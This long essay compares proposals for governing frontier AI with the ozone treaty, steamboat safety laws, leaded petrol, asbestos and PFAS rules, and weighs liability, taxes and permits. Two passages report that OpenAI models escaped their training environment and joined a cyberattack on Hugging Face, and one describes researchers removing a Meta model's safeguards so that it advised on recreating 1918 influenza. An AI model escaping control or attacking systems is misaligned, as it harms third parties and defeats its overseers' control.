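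Precedents for individual elements of an AI treaty do not show that those elements would work together. Some elements also have no counterpart in the ozone treaty, which limited the production of chemicals but not research on them. Scher concedes that a ban on AI research would be hard to verify.

One researcher in climate governance argues that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave governments measurable indicators to act on, and that capability thresholds could do the same for AI. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator must take a set action. For instance, a law might bar a developer from releasing a model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work. The tests that METR, a research organisation, already runs on new models could be a starting point.

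Her proposal would also make it costly to leave an AI treaty, for example by making access to members' markets depend on compliance, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) draws a similar lesson about using incentives and penalties to address cyber threats.

Capability thresholds are harder to set than limits on tonnes of a chemical. The researcher acknowledges that benchmarks have proved difficult to choose because frontier models change so fast. A model's test results also depend partly on how hard the testers try, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever measures it. A threshold that applies only at release also doesn't prevent accidents before then. Common Dreams reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment during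 an exercise and took part in a days-long cyberattack on Hugging Face, another technology firm.

Hausenloy and colleagues want to intervene earlier, because a system could become dangerous during training. They propose an international institution, MAGIC, as the only place where anyone may develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, or compute. The paper suggests starting with a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations and lowering it as better algorithms get more out of the same compute. The ozone treaty did not have to tighten its limits for this reason, because a tonne of a given CFC did not become more destructive from year to year.

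The ozone precedent takes up only a few lines of the paper's conclusion, which describe how countries moved from CFCs to safer HFCs by treaty. A footnote adds the replacement of leaded petrol. In both cases governments forced companies to replace a harmful product, but they did not put all further development in one institution, and companies went on competing to make refrigerants and fuel. Under the paper's proposal, member states would receive a share of the benefits, such as new medicines, but the paper expressly leaves political feasibility aside. It therefore describes what a very strict treaty could contain and gives little reason to think the United States and China would sign it.

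*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) recommends the sequence governments followed with the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. States would first sign a general convention that sets out shared goals and principles and establishes a regular conference. They would then negotiate separate protocols on subjects such as public safety, military AI and the sharing of economic benefits. A dispute about one subject would not have to delay agreement on another.

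The public safety protocol would come first, and would treat AI systems according to how much risk they pose to the world:

| Risk | International rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | None, though countries may set their own |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety measures exist |

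A core group of countries could adopt the protocol, but the paper says it should eventually apply everywhere, so that no country can impose unacceptable risks on the others. Much would depend on assigning each system to the right level.

The paper's examples of framework conventions are the UN treaties on climate change and organised crime. The climate convention shows that the sequence alone guarantees little. Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate* points out that global emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report. The Kyoto Protocol, which followed the climate convention, classed China as a developing country and so did not require it to cut emissions. According to Tech Policy Press, this caused a backlash among American politicians, who feared for their country's competitiveness. The Montreal Protocol gave developing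 countries more time but still set limits for them.

Some governments now want more specific commitments. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

### Why critics call ozone an easy case

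Solomon, the scientist whom Harris and Raskin invited to explain the ozone precedent, has serious doubts about whether it applies to AI. CFCs were a minor product even for the companies that made them, and she believes the companies gave them up partly because there was not enough profit to justify a long fight. She says she is no expert on AI, but she doubts AI companies will do the same, because they expect to make enormous amounts of money. Americans also stopped buying spray cans before any treaty existed, and she is not sure governments would have acted if they hadn't. She thinks AI is too new for the public to have formed a settled view of it.

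Scher compares a CFC market of roughly $10 billion at the time of the treaty with the $4 trillion share value of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures sales and the second reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry was. Investors' expectations have risen further since he spoke in August 2025. The Irish news site The Journal reports in *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'* that investors briefly valued Anthropic alone at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026.

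CFCs also had a short list of uses, and engineers could look for a replacement for each. A refrigerator needs a fluid that evaporates and condenses at the right temperatures, but the fluid doesn't have to contain chlorine. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same model may write software for hospitals and help a criminal hack into one. Scher observes that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, which makes it difficult to remove the danger without making it less useful. Hausenloy and colleagues would leave alone narrow systems, such as those that analyse medical images. They hope for safer designs for general systems, but admit that those proposed so far cannot compete with today's models.

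Supporters answer that the chemical companies did not have replacements ready either. Solomon calls the belief that they did an "urban myth", and says that companies rarely look for alternatives until someone pressures them. This is a reason to doubt AI companies when they say there is no other way to build AI, but it does not show that a safer way exists.

The critics' other main argument is about national power. Governments expect AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, whereas no country depended on CFC products such as hair spray for its security. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign policy institute, sees a "fundamental misalignment" among the main players: countries that want growth will not accept the burden of regulation, and rivals cannot trust each other to limit military capabilities. It thinks rapid progress may be possible only once the consequences of inaction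 become too severe.

Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) describes the same mistrust. Washington fears that binding rules would weaken American firms while China advances, and Beijing has reasons to resist rules that others have written. But the article argues that this makes internationally verified standards more necessary, since otherwise each country will press ahead for fear that the others are doing so. The two positions are compatible, because countries may badly need an agreement they cannot reach.

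Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, have argued both sides. On 16 September 2024, the treaty's 37th anniversary, Tom Dlal praised it as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter replied that ozone was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, very few production plants and easy substitution, and was therefore a misleading guide to harder problems such as climate change and AI. Another answered that the treaty had still required a joint decision, and that AI was concentrated too. This commenter argued that a government could pause frontier models for a while fairly easily, because only a handful of companies had them, all in one country.

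The reply addresses the number of firms but not whether they have a substitute product. A government can give orders to five companies more easily than to five thousand, but the five will resist just as hard if they have nothing else to sell. The claim that all the leading companies are in one country also makes a pause look easier than it is, because the American government worries about what Chinese companies would do in the meantime. Researchers who want a treaty against fossil fuels have met a similar difficulty. *World Ozone Day*, from the German development research institute IDOS, looks to the ozone treaty for lessons but concedes that a fossil fuel treaty could not replicate all the factors behind the earlier treaty's success.

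### Comparing AI with other restrained technologies

Ozone is only one case, so Charlie Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked at several technologies that people had restrained. He was responding to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who argues in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press always spread eventually. Harrison replies that even a short delay could matter for AI, and that electricity is a poor comparison because individual inventors developed it, whereas a few very rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China.

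Harrison chose his cases by looking at the forces driving a technology and the reasons for restraining it. The driving forces were who develops the technology and how much academic, strategic, commercial and public value it has. The reasons for restraint included whether people feared a catastrophe and whether a "warning shot" had demonstrated the danger. He also required some form of protest, which he defines broadly enough to include public advocacy. His cases were nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, CFCs, genetically modified crops, and experiments in cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere.

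For each case he guessed how much difference activists had made, measured as the probability of the outcome with protests minus its probability without them. For example, if a ban had a 60% chance with protests and would have had a 45% chance without them, the protests' influence was 15 percentage points.

| Outcome | Harrison's guess at activists' influence |
|---|---|
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25% |
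| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10% |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30% |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50% |

These numbers are rough. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, says he may have overlooked important factors, and discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. In all his cases, people at least partly restrained a technology, so the cases cannot show how often such attempts fail.

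The figures for CFCs are low because other explanations are possible. In Britain, the environmental group Friends of the Earth encouraged a boycott of products containing CFCs, and the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation, which helped governments tighten the treaty in 1990. But the industry may have changed its mind because substitutes had become more profitable. Scientists who advised the American government also pushed for a strict treaty. Harrison thinks the activists made these scientists' work easier.

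He is cautious about applying the case to AI. He sees no obvious substitute for frontier models, so companies are less likely to support phasing them out. Countries also had good self-interested reasons to sign the Montreal Protocol. The same might be true of AI if competition is a "suicide race", he writes, but governments are not behaving as if they believe it is. He suggests that a warning shot could change this. He also argues that campaigners can sometimes succeed without one, because European opinion turned against the crops before any disaster.

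A reader objected that AI is more like railroads than like CFCs. The reader argued that no companies behind Harrison's technologies were willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers didn't see any of those technologies as uniquely important for competitiveness. Policymakers would see AI as more like CFCs only if there were a clear scientific consensus that it threatens human survival.

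Harrison accepted that AI may have more strategic value than his examples but thought the objection was overstated. Spending on AI lobbying was far lower than the reader imagined, and other industries had also had a lot to lose. German energy companies stood to earn about €73 billion in extra profits from a 2010 law that let nuclear plants run longer, but the government still closed the plants. Some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons vital to national security, but Sweden gave up its programme. Harrison had not studied railroads and left open whether they were a good comparison.

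### The factual questions in dispute

| Question | People who cite the ozone treaty | People who call ozone an easy case |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies replace dangerous AI with something safer? | Chemical companies found most replacements only under pressure, and AI companies have hardly looked | No known product does what frontier models do |
| Does a country gain by restraining its own developers if others do not? | Yes, if the likely alternative is losing control of AI | No, it gives up income and military strength to its rivals |
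| Is there enough evidence, and enough time, to act? | Governments limited CFCs before scientists had settled every question | AI has no measurement comparable to the ozone hole, and it changes much faster |
| Can inspectors detect violations? | Large-scale training needs many chips and a great deal of electricity | Small data centres, research and software are easier to hide |

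## National safety law as the precedent: steamboats, leaded petrol and asbestos

Governments brought most dangerous industries under control without a treaty. A national legislature passed a law after a disaster, the law turned out to have gaps, and later legislators closed some of them after further disasters. If AI follows this course, regulating it won't require the United States and China to agree, but some people will be hurt first and the first law will probably be a poor one.

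Of the three cases, steamboats are the best example of a law making a technology safer when it has no substitute. American trade depended on steamboats, and Congress made them safer without banning them. If AI is similar, governments could reduce its dangers even though companies have no substitute to sell.

### Three steamboat laws in 33 years

Steamboats opened the Mississippi and its tributaries to trade in the early 19th century, but their boilers sometimes burst and killed people on board. State governments were the first to try to prevent this. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and five other states followed over the next decade, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. These laws achieved almost nothing because they applied only to travel within each state.

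In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law less than three months later. The Act required owners to have a licence, which they could get only by showing inspectors' certificates that the hull and boilers were sound. Inspectors had to examine hulls once a year and boilers every six months. If a boiler burst, courts would presume negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour.

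Congress did not define what made a boiler sound. Local federal judges, who seldom knew much about steam, appointed the inspectors, and the boat's owner paid each inspector five dollars per inspection. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, point out that these fees were the inspectors' only income, which gave them little reason to be strict. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even honest inspectors usually checked the boiler only by eye, which reveals little about whether it will hold pressure.

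The lifeboat rule also left out river steamers, setting a minimum number of boats only for steamers at sea and on the largest lakes. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay*, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, caught fire on the Hudson River after racing a competitor. At least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stricter law 33 days later.

The Act of 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by pumping water into it at one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would split and leak during this test, without the violent release of energy that makes steam dangerous. A standard new boiler, 42 inches across with iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, could run at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165 in the test.

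Boilers also had to have metal parts that would melt and let the steam out if the boiler overheated. Crews sometimes weighed down safety valves to gain speed, so inspectors could put one valve out of their reach. Engineers and pilots now needed a yearly licence, which they could lose for negligence. The government paid the inspectors. Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the president, checked the work of local boards and met each year to agree on common rules.

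Some gaps in the steamboat law were deliberate. In *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter published in Scientific American in 1853, an engineer who had worked for the bill explained that it left out ferries and tugs because rules for them could not have got past the opposition of "Mr. Vanderbilt and others". He also complained that the new administration was replacing competent supervisors with men who knew nothing about steamboats.

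The worst disaster happened under this stricter law. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Probably more than 1,700 died. The boat was grossly overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, although the 1852 Act already required safe boilers and let inspectors limit passenger numbers on long voyages. Congress added technical rules in 1866, and in 1871 it gave a national Steamboat Inspection Service wider powers, including licensing captains and chief mates. The US Coast Guard does this work today.

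*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law-review article on AI regulation, treats central oversight as the great advance of 1871. That somewhat undervalues the supervising inspectors of 1852, who could already report a negligent local board to the Treasury. The *Sultana* sailed because officials failed to enforce existing rules.

### What the explosion figures show

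Langlois and colleagues collected yearly figures on explosions on the western rivers and on the total distance travelled by passengers and crew. Dividing explosions by distance gives a rate per person-mile (one person travelling one mile). The table averages their yearly rates for the periods before, between and after the first two laws.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
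|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

Travel was becoming safer before Congress acted, so these averages alone don't show that the laws worked. The economists therefore estimated the long-term trend and checked whether the rates fell below it after each law. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 Act but a clear effect of the 1852 Act. Their estimates imply about 65% fewer explosions and more than 80% fewer deaths after 1852 than if the trend had continued.

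The result for the 1838 law is less certain than that for the 1852 law. The explosion rate more than halved between 1838 and 1839 and then stayed below its level in most earlier years. The drop may have been part of the general improvement, but 36 yearly figures are too few to rule out that the 1838 law helped.

The benefit of the 1852 Act also shrank over time. Langlois and colleagues estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual figure was 2.2 in both years. The law may mainly have brought forward improvements that boatbuilders were going to make anyway, but it still saved the people who would have died in the meantime.

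Reported death tolls from the period vary widely. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, reports more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the Act. The economists' data imply about 240 deaths from 16 explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. The difference in waters covered does not explain why the larger toll comes from fewer explosions.

Much of the long-term improvement came from better equipment and knowledge. New pumps kept boilers supplied with water while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the causes, in what historians consider its first grant for scientific research. The team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the belief that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Few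 boatmen saw the report, because only 500 copies were printed separately, but in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of another report that summarised it. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have improved safety more than the inspections did. They didn't measure its effect separately, so this is a conjecture, but it is a reason for governments to fund AI safety research as well as pass laws.

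By 1860 collisions had replaced boiler explosions as the main danger on American steamboats. Osborne cites a count of 487 deaths in the first eleven months of that year, 308 in collisions and 93 in explosions.

### The steamboat laws and California's SB 1047

Lindsey uses this history to judge SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. A state agency and a Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them.

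Critics said that the bill would not prevent harm and would slow AI development. Lindsey supports the first criticism by pointing to a flaw in the definition. The bill covered a model only if it passed both a compute threshold and a price threshold, but computing gets cheaper every year. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that training with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and only $31 million by 2029. A developer could then have trained an equally large model and escaped the law because the training cost too little. The state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but could not have lowered the price threshold.

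Better algorithms cause a similar problem. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 3% of the compute threshold in SB 1047, yet outscored models that had been at the frontier a few months earlier. An early draft of the bill had covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause under industry pressure.

Lindsey finds the same fault in the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which required accurate labels but not effective medicines. A seller who listed the ingredients correctly could still claim that a tonic cured cancer. SB 1047 likewise regulated models by what went into them rather than by what they could do.

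The Meat Inspection Act of the same year shows how an industry can benefit from its own regulation. The biggest meatpackers supported inspection once they knew taxpayers would pay for it, while smaller competitors struggled with the other costs of complying. Lindsey worries that AI companies would gain similar influence over a board that needed their expertise. One possible model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors have offices at the power plants but report to administrators elsewhere.

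The second criticism, that regulation slows development, has a precedent in Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle. It also limited speeds to 4 miles per hour on open roads and 2 in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, but the same limits applied to light motor cars when inventors developed them two decades later. Parliament repealed the flag rule in 1896. Commentators have blamed it for Britain's late start in making cars, though Lindsey does not try to prove this.

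Whether technical experts can revise a law's details is a more useful distinction than whether the law is precise. Lindsey criticises the 1838 Act for being vague and praises the 1852 Act for being precise, but the Red Flag Act was very precise too. The Steamboat Inspection Service could write new safety rules as boats changed, whereas motorists had to wait for a new Act of Parliament. Lindsey's complaint that SB 1047 left too much to an agency is therefore weaker than the complaint about its fixed price threshold. Expert agencies can still make mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes engineers' revolt against a safety device that the Treasury Department introduced under the 1852 Act.

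### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

A law can also fail because it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Under the 1906 food and drug law, the government had to show that an added ingredient might injure health before it could remove a food from sale. Congress reversed the burden for new medicines in 1938, after a drug company dissolved a medicine in a poisonous liquid and killed more than 100 people. Manufacturers then had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but no such rule applied to petrol.

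Tetraethyl lead stops "knocking", in which petrol burns at the wrong moment and damages the engine. Chemists at General Motors discovered this in 1921, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations. Workers making the additive for General Motors and DuPont had also died. New York City and several other places banned the sale of leaded petrol.

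The head of the US Public Health Service called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925, and the manufacturer of the lead additive suspended sales. The companies argued that motoring needed the additive and that they could protect their workers. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Neither side had measured what small doses of lead did to people over many years.

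A committee of scientists then had about seven months to investigate. It compared drivers and garage workers exposed to leaded petrol with others who were not, and found no clear cases of poisoning. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, but it recommended further research because harm might take longer to appear. Sales resumed, and the government left most of the research to the industry.

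Robert Kehoe was the leading authority for the next four decades. His laboratory at the University of Cincinnati received money from General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl, the company that sold the additive. Kehoe found lead in everybody he tested, including Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, and concluded that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a certain level. But the villagers were a poor comparison because they absorbed lead from glazed pottery. Kehoe also insisted that anyone who wanted restrictions should first show that leaded petrol had harmed the public.

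Critics could hardly meet that demand. They had little data of their own, and by then everybody had absorbed some lead, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Independent evidence came from researchers such as Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, who was using lead to calculate the age of the Earth and kept finding contamination in his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, and studies of old ice and ancient bones later supported him.

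Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician, measured children's exposure to lead by collecting their baby teeth, which store lead as they grow. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that schoolchildren near Boston with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least, after allowing for differences such as the mother's intelligence. Teachers also rated the high-lead group as more easily distracted. Critics with ties to the lead industry later accused Needleman of scientific misconduct, but official inquiries cleared him.

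The United States had begun to cut lead in petrol before Needleman's study, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Car makers fitted these from 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants, so new cars needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol. Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm, but in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that a significant risk was enough. The EPA reduced the limit to a tenth of a gram per gallon in 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

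The companies could therefore keep selling leaded petrol for about half a century while the question remained open. AI companies would benefit in the same way if regulators had to prove a model harmful before restricting it. Outside researchers can test an AI model much sooner than Patterson and Needleman could measure lead, but only after the company gives them access. The company also keeps most of the information about how people use the model.

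### How the US ban on asbestos failed in court

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat. Inhaling the fibres causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, usually decades later. By the 1980s the danger was well established, but the courts still blocked the EPA's attempt to ban asbestos.

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered companies to stop making, importing and selling nearly all asbestos products in stages by 1997. It relied on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which it had also used to ban CFC spray cans. The Act let the EPA restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but only by the "least burdensome" means that would give adequate protection. Asbestos companies sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

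The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. They objected that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly examined the options in between. Before it could ban a product, the agency now had to do the following:

1. Estimate the costs and benefits of milder measures, such as warning labels, and show that none of them was adequate.
2. Consider the dangers of likely substitutes. For example, brakes without asbestos might work less well and cause crashes.
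3. Show that the benefits of the ban were reasonable in relation to its cost.

For asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings, the court calculated that companies would spend $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years. After this defeat, the EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the same section until 2019, when it banned methylene chloride in consumer paint strippers. American companies used less and less asbestos anyway, partly because they feared compensation claims.

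In 2016 Congress changed the law so that the EPA must ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. The agency still considers cost when choosing restrictions, but no longer has to find the least burdensome one. In March 2024 it used these powers to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos the United States still imported. The ban stopped imports for chlorine factories, the largest remaining users, but gave some of them up to 12 years to replace their equipment. It does not cover asbestos already in buildings. Industry groups challenged the ban in the same appeals court that had struck down the first one. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the ban, then dropped the plan within weeks.

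The asbestos case shows that the wording of a law can stop a regulator even when the danger is clear. An AI regulator would find it even harder than the EPA did to meet the standard the court applied in 1991, because nobody can estimate how many lives a restriction on a particular model would save. The EPA had such an estimate for asbestos roof coatings.

### Forever chemicals and the measurement of exposure

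The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) compares AI with PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in products such as raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, but the company suppressed the evidence. By the time public research caught up decades later, the chemicals were in drinking water and in people's blood.

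According to the essay, some of the harm from AI will also build up unnoticed. A job applicant rejected by a company's software can see what happened, but software that ranks certain applicants slightly lower every time may harm just as many people without anyone realising. Nobody could say which applicants would otherwise have got a job, just as doctors usually cannot tell which cancers a chemical caused.

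Regulators would therefore have to measure people's exposure to AI and compare the effects of different amounts. American agencies faced this task with chemicals in the 1970s, when better instruments began to detect tiny quantities. Different agencies produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies. In 1983 a report by the National Academy of Sciences, known as the Red Book, divided the work into four steps:

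1. Find out whether the substance can cause harm.
2. Estimate how the harm changes with the dose.
3. Measure how many people are exposed, and to how much.
4. Combine the results into an estimate of the risk.

The second step often depends on an assumption. Suppose that 1% of people who receive 100 units of a chemical develop cancer, but no study is large enough to detect an effect at 1 unit. If the risk is proportional to the dose, 1 unit causes cancer in one person in 10,000, or 10,000 people if 100 million receive it. If the chemical is harmless below 10 units, 1 unit causes no cancer. Kehoe assumed that lead was harmless below a certain dose.

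The Red Book recommended separating the scientific estimate of risk from the political decision about how much risk to accept. The essay warns that tests of AI models mix the two, because a developer's choice of test may predetermine its conclusion that a model is fit for release. Governments can also mix them. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk, although there was no new evidence. The essay also reports a proposed rule that would weaken the methods behind American chemical regulation, including the asbestos rules.

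This argument is most convincing for harms that come from many ordinary uses. Researchers can learn little from average exposure about the risk that one person will use a model to make a pathogen. The essay itself points out that a chemical stays the same, while a small change to an AI model can make it much less safe. Restricting systems that produce text also raises questions of free speech. Finally, AI leaves nothing in the body that a researcher like Needleman could measure, so researchers would need records of use, which the companies hold.

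### AI laws now in force or enacted

A year after the veto of SB 1047, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it has no price threshold, so cheaper computing no longer exempts a model, but it still covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois has enacted its own law, SB 315.

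The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test the models itself, fine companies and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The strictest duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can extend them to a smaller model that is just as capable. The EU could therefore cover an efficient model like DeepSeek R1, which California's law would miss.

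| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026, for general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

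These three laws are weaker than the Steamboat Act of 1838 in that they let an AI developer release a model without a regulator's approval, whereas a steamboat owner needed an inspector's certificate before carrying passengers. Like the 1838 Act, they leave the standard of safety vague. Developers largely write their own safety plans and choose their own tests, and no rule is as definite as the 165 pounds per square inch set in 1852. However, the European Commission can investigate a model on its own initiative after release, a power the early inspectors lacked.

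The duty to report incidents may be the most useful part, because an AI regulator could then learn from failures that hurt nobody as well as from disasters. Congress learned about steamboats mainly from disasters that got heavy newspaper coverage.

### When the first accident is irreparable

Society can learn from accidents only if it survives them in good enough shape to do so. Congress could still pass a better law even after the *Sultana* exploded, and there were enough smaller explosions to show what was going wrong. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen might kill millions before anyone could amend a law, and if people permanently lost control of AI, they would be unable to correct the mistake.

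In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) calls for rules that anticipate unlikely but catastrophic harms from AI. Companies have little reason to prevent these events because most of the harm would fall on others, and ordinary policy analysis tends to ignore dangers that seem unlikely or are hard to quantify. Kolt wants regulators to give more weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing 10 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is 10,000, but a regulator who waits for evidence of harm will see none in 999 cases out of 1,000.

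Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also want oversight to begin before harm occurs and to cover research and development. They describe an experiment in which researchers spent roughly $200 removing the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost about $5 million to train. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues note that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The experiment is still a problem for anyone who relies on later correction, because nobody can recall a model that people have already copied, whereas an inspector could keep an unsafe steamboat in port.

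Supporters of national law can reply that it can apply before a disaster happens. Since 1938, drug companies have had to prove that new medicines are safe, and a legislature could require the same of frontier AI developers. Smaller accidents may also provide a warning, as the cyberattack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face did in July 2026. But a minor accident helps prevent a catastrophe only if the two have similar causes. Better protection against hacking, for example, would do little to stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen.

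Approval before release could repeat the mistake of the Red Flag Act by delaying useful products because of dangers that engineers would have dealt with. Parliament could repeal the Act, however late, but nobody could undo an engineered pandemic. This is a good reason to require approval for the few models that might cause irreparable harm and to regulate the rest as experience accumulates. Those few models are hard to identify in advance, since even their developers do not know everything they can do. A country that required approval would also remain exposed to models from countries that did not, whereas a badly inspected steamboat mainly endangered the people on board.

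## Making the firm pay: taxes, permits and liability

Safety laws specify what a company must do or may not sell. Many economists would rather make the company pay for the harm it risks and let it decide for itself. They argue that a developer that had to pay for the whole expected harm of releasing an AI model would release only models that do more good than harm, so the government would not have to ban anything. But the worst AI accidents could cost far more than any company owns.

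### A release that earns $2 billion and risks $1 trillion

Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a new model, and there is a 1% chance that the model will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so on average the release would leave society $8 billion worse off.

Now suppose the law makes the company pay for all the damage it causes. The company has assets of $100 billion, so it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it expects to earn. It therefore releases the model, and if the disaster happens, the victims bear the other $900 billion.

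The company will also spend too little on safety. Suppose that better testing and safeguards would cost $1.2 billion and reduce the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.05%. This would cut the expected harm from $10 billion to $0.5 billion, but it would save the company only $0.95 billion in expected payments, so the company earns more by skipping the safety work.

| Rule | Expected profit if it releases now | Expected profit if it does the safety work first |
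|---|---|---|
| No liability | $2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Liability, limited by the company's assets | $1 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Tax equal to the expected harm | −$8 billion | $0.3 billion |

A tax works better here because the company pays it before the release, while it still has the money. The company would owe $10 billion if it released the model now and $0.5 billion if it did the safety work first, so it would do that work. The government can set the tax without knowing which safeguards are best, but it has to estimate the probability and size of the disaster. If it wrongly put the chance at 0.1%, it would charge only $1 billion for an immediate release, and the company would release the model without doing the safety work.

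Compulsory insurance would leave that estimate to insurers, who lose money if they get it wrong. Full cover would cost at least $10 billion, so it would have the same effect as the tax. No insurer could pay out $1 trillion, but partial cover might be enough. At a 1% risk, a policy covering the first $200 billion of damage would cost about $2 billion, which is all the company hoped to earn.

With permits, the government instead decides how much total risk to accept. Suppose each permit covers $1 billion of expected harm and companies can trade fractions of one. The company would need ten permits to release its model now, but only half a permit after the safety work. If permits cost $100 million each, releasing now is still more profitable. At $200 million, the company would break even by releasing now but earn $0.7 billion by doing the safety work first. The policy therefore depends on the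 government issuing few enough permits to keep the price high.

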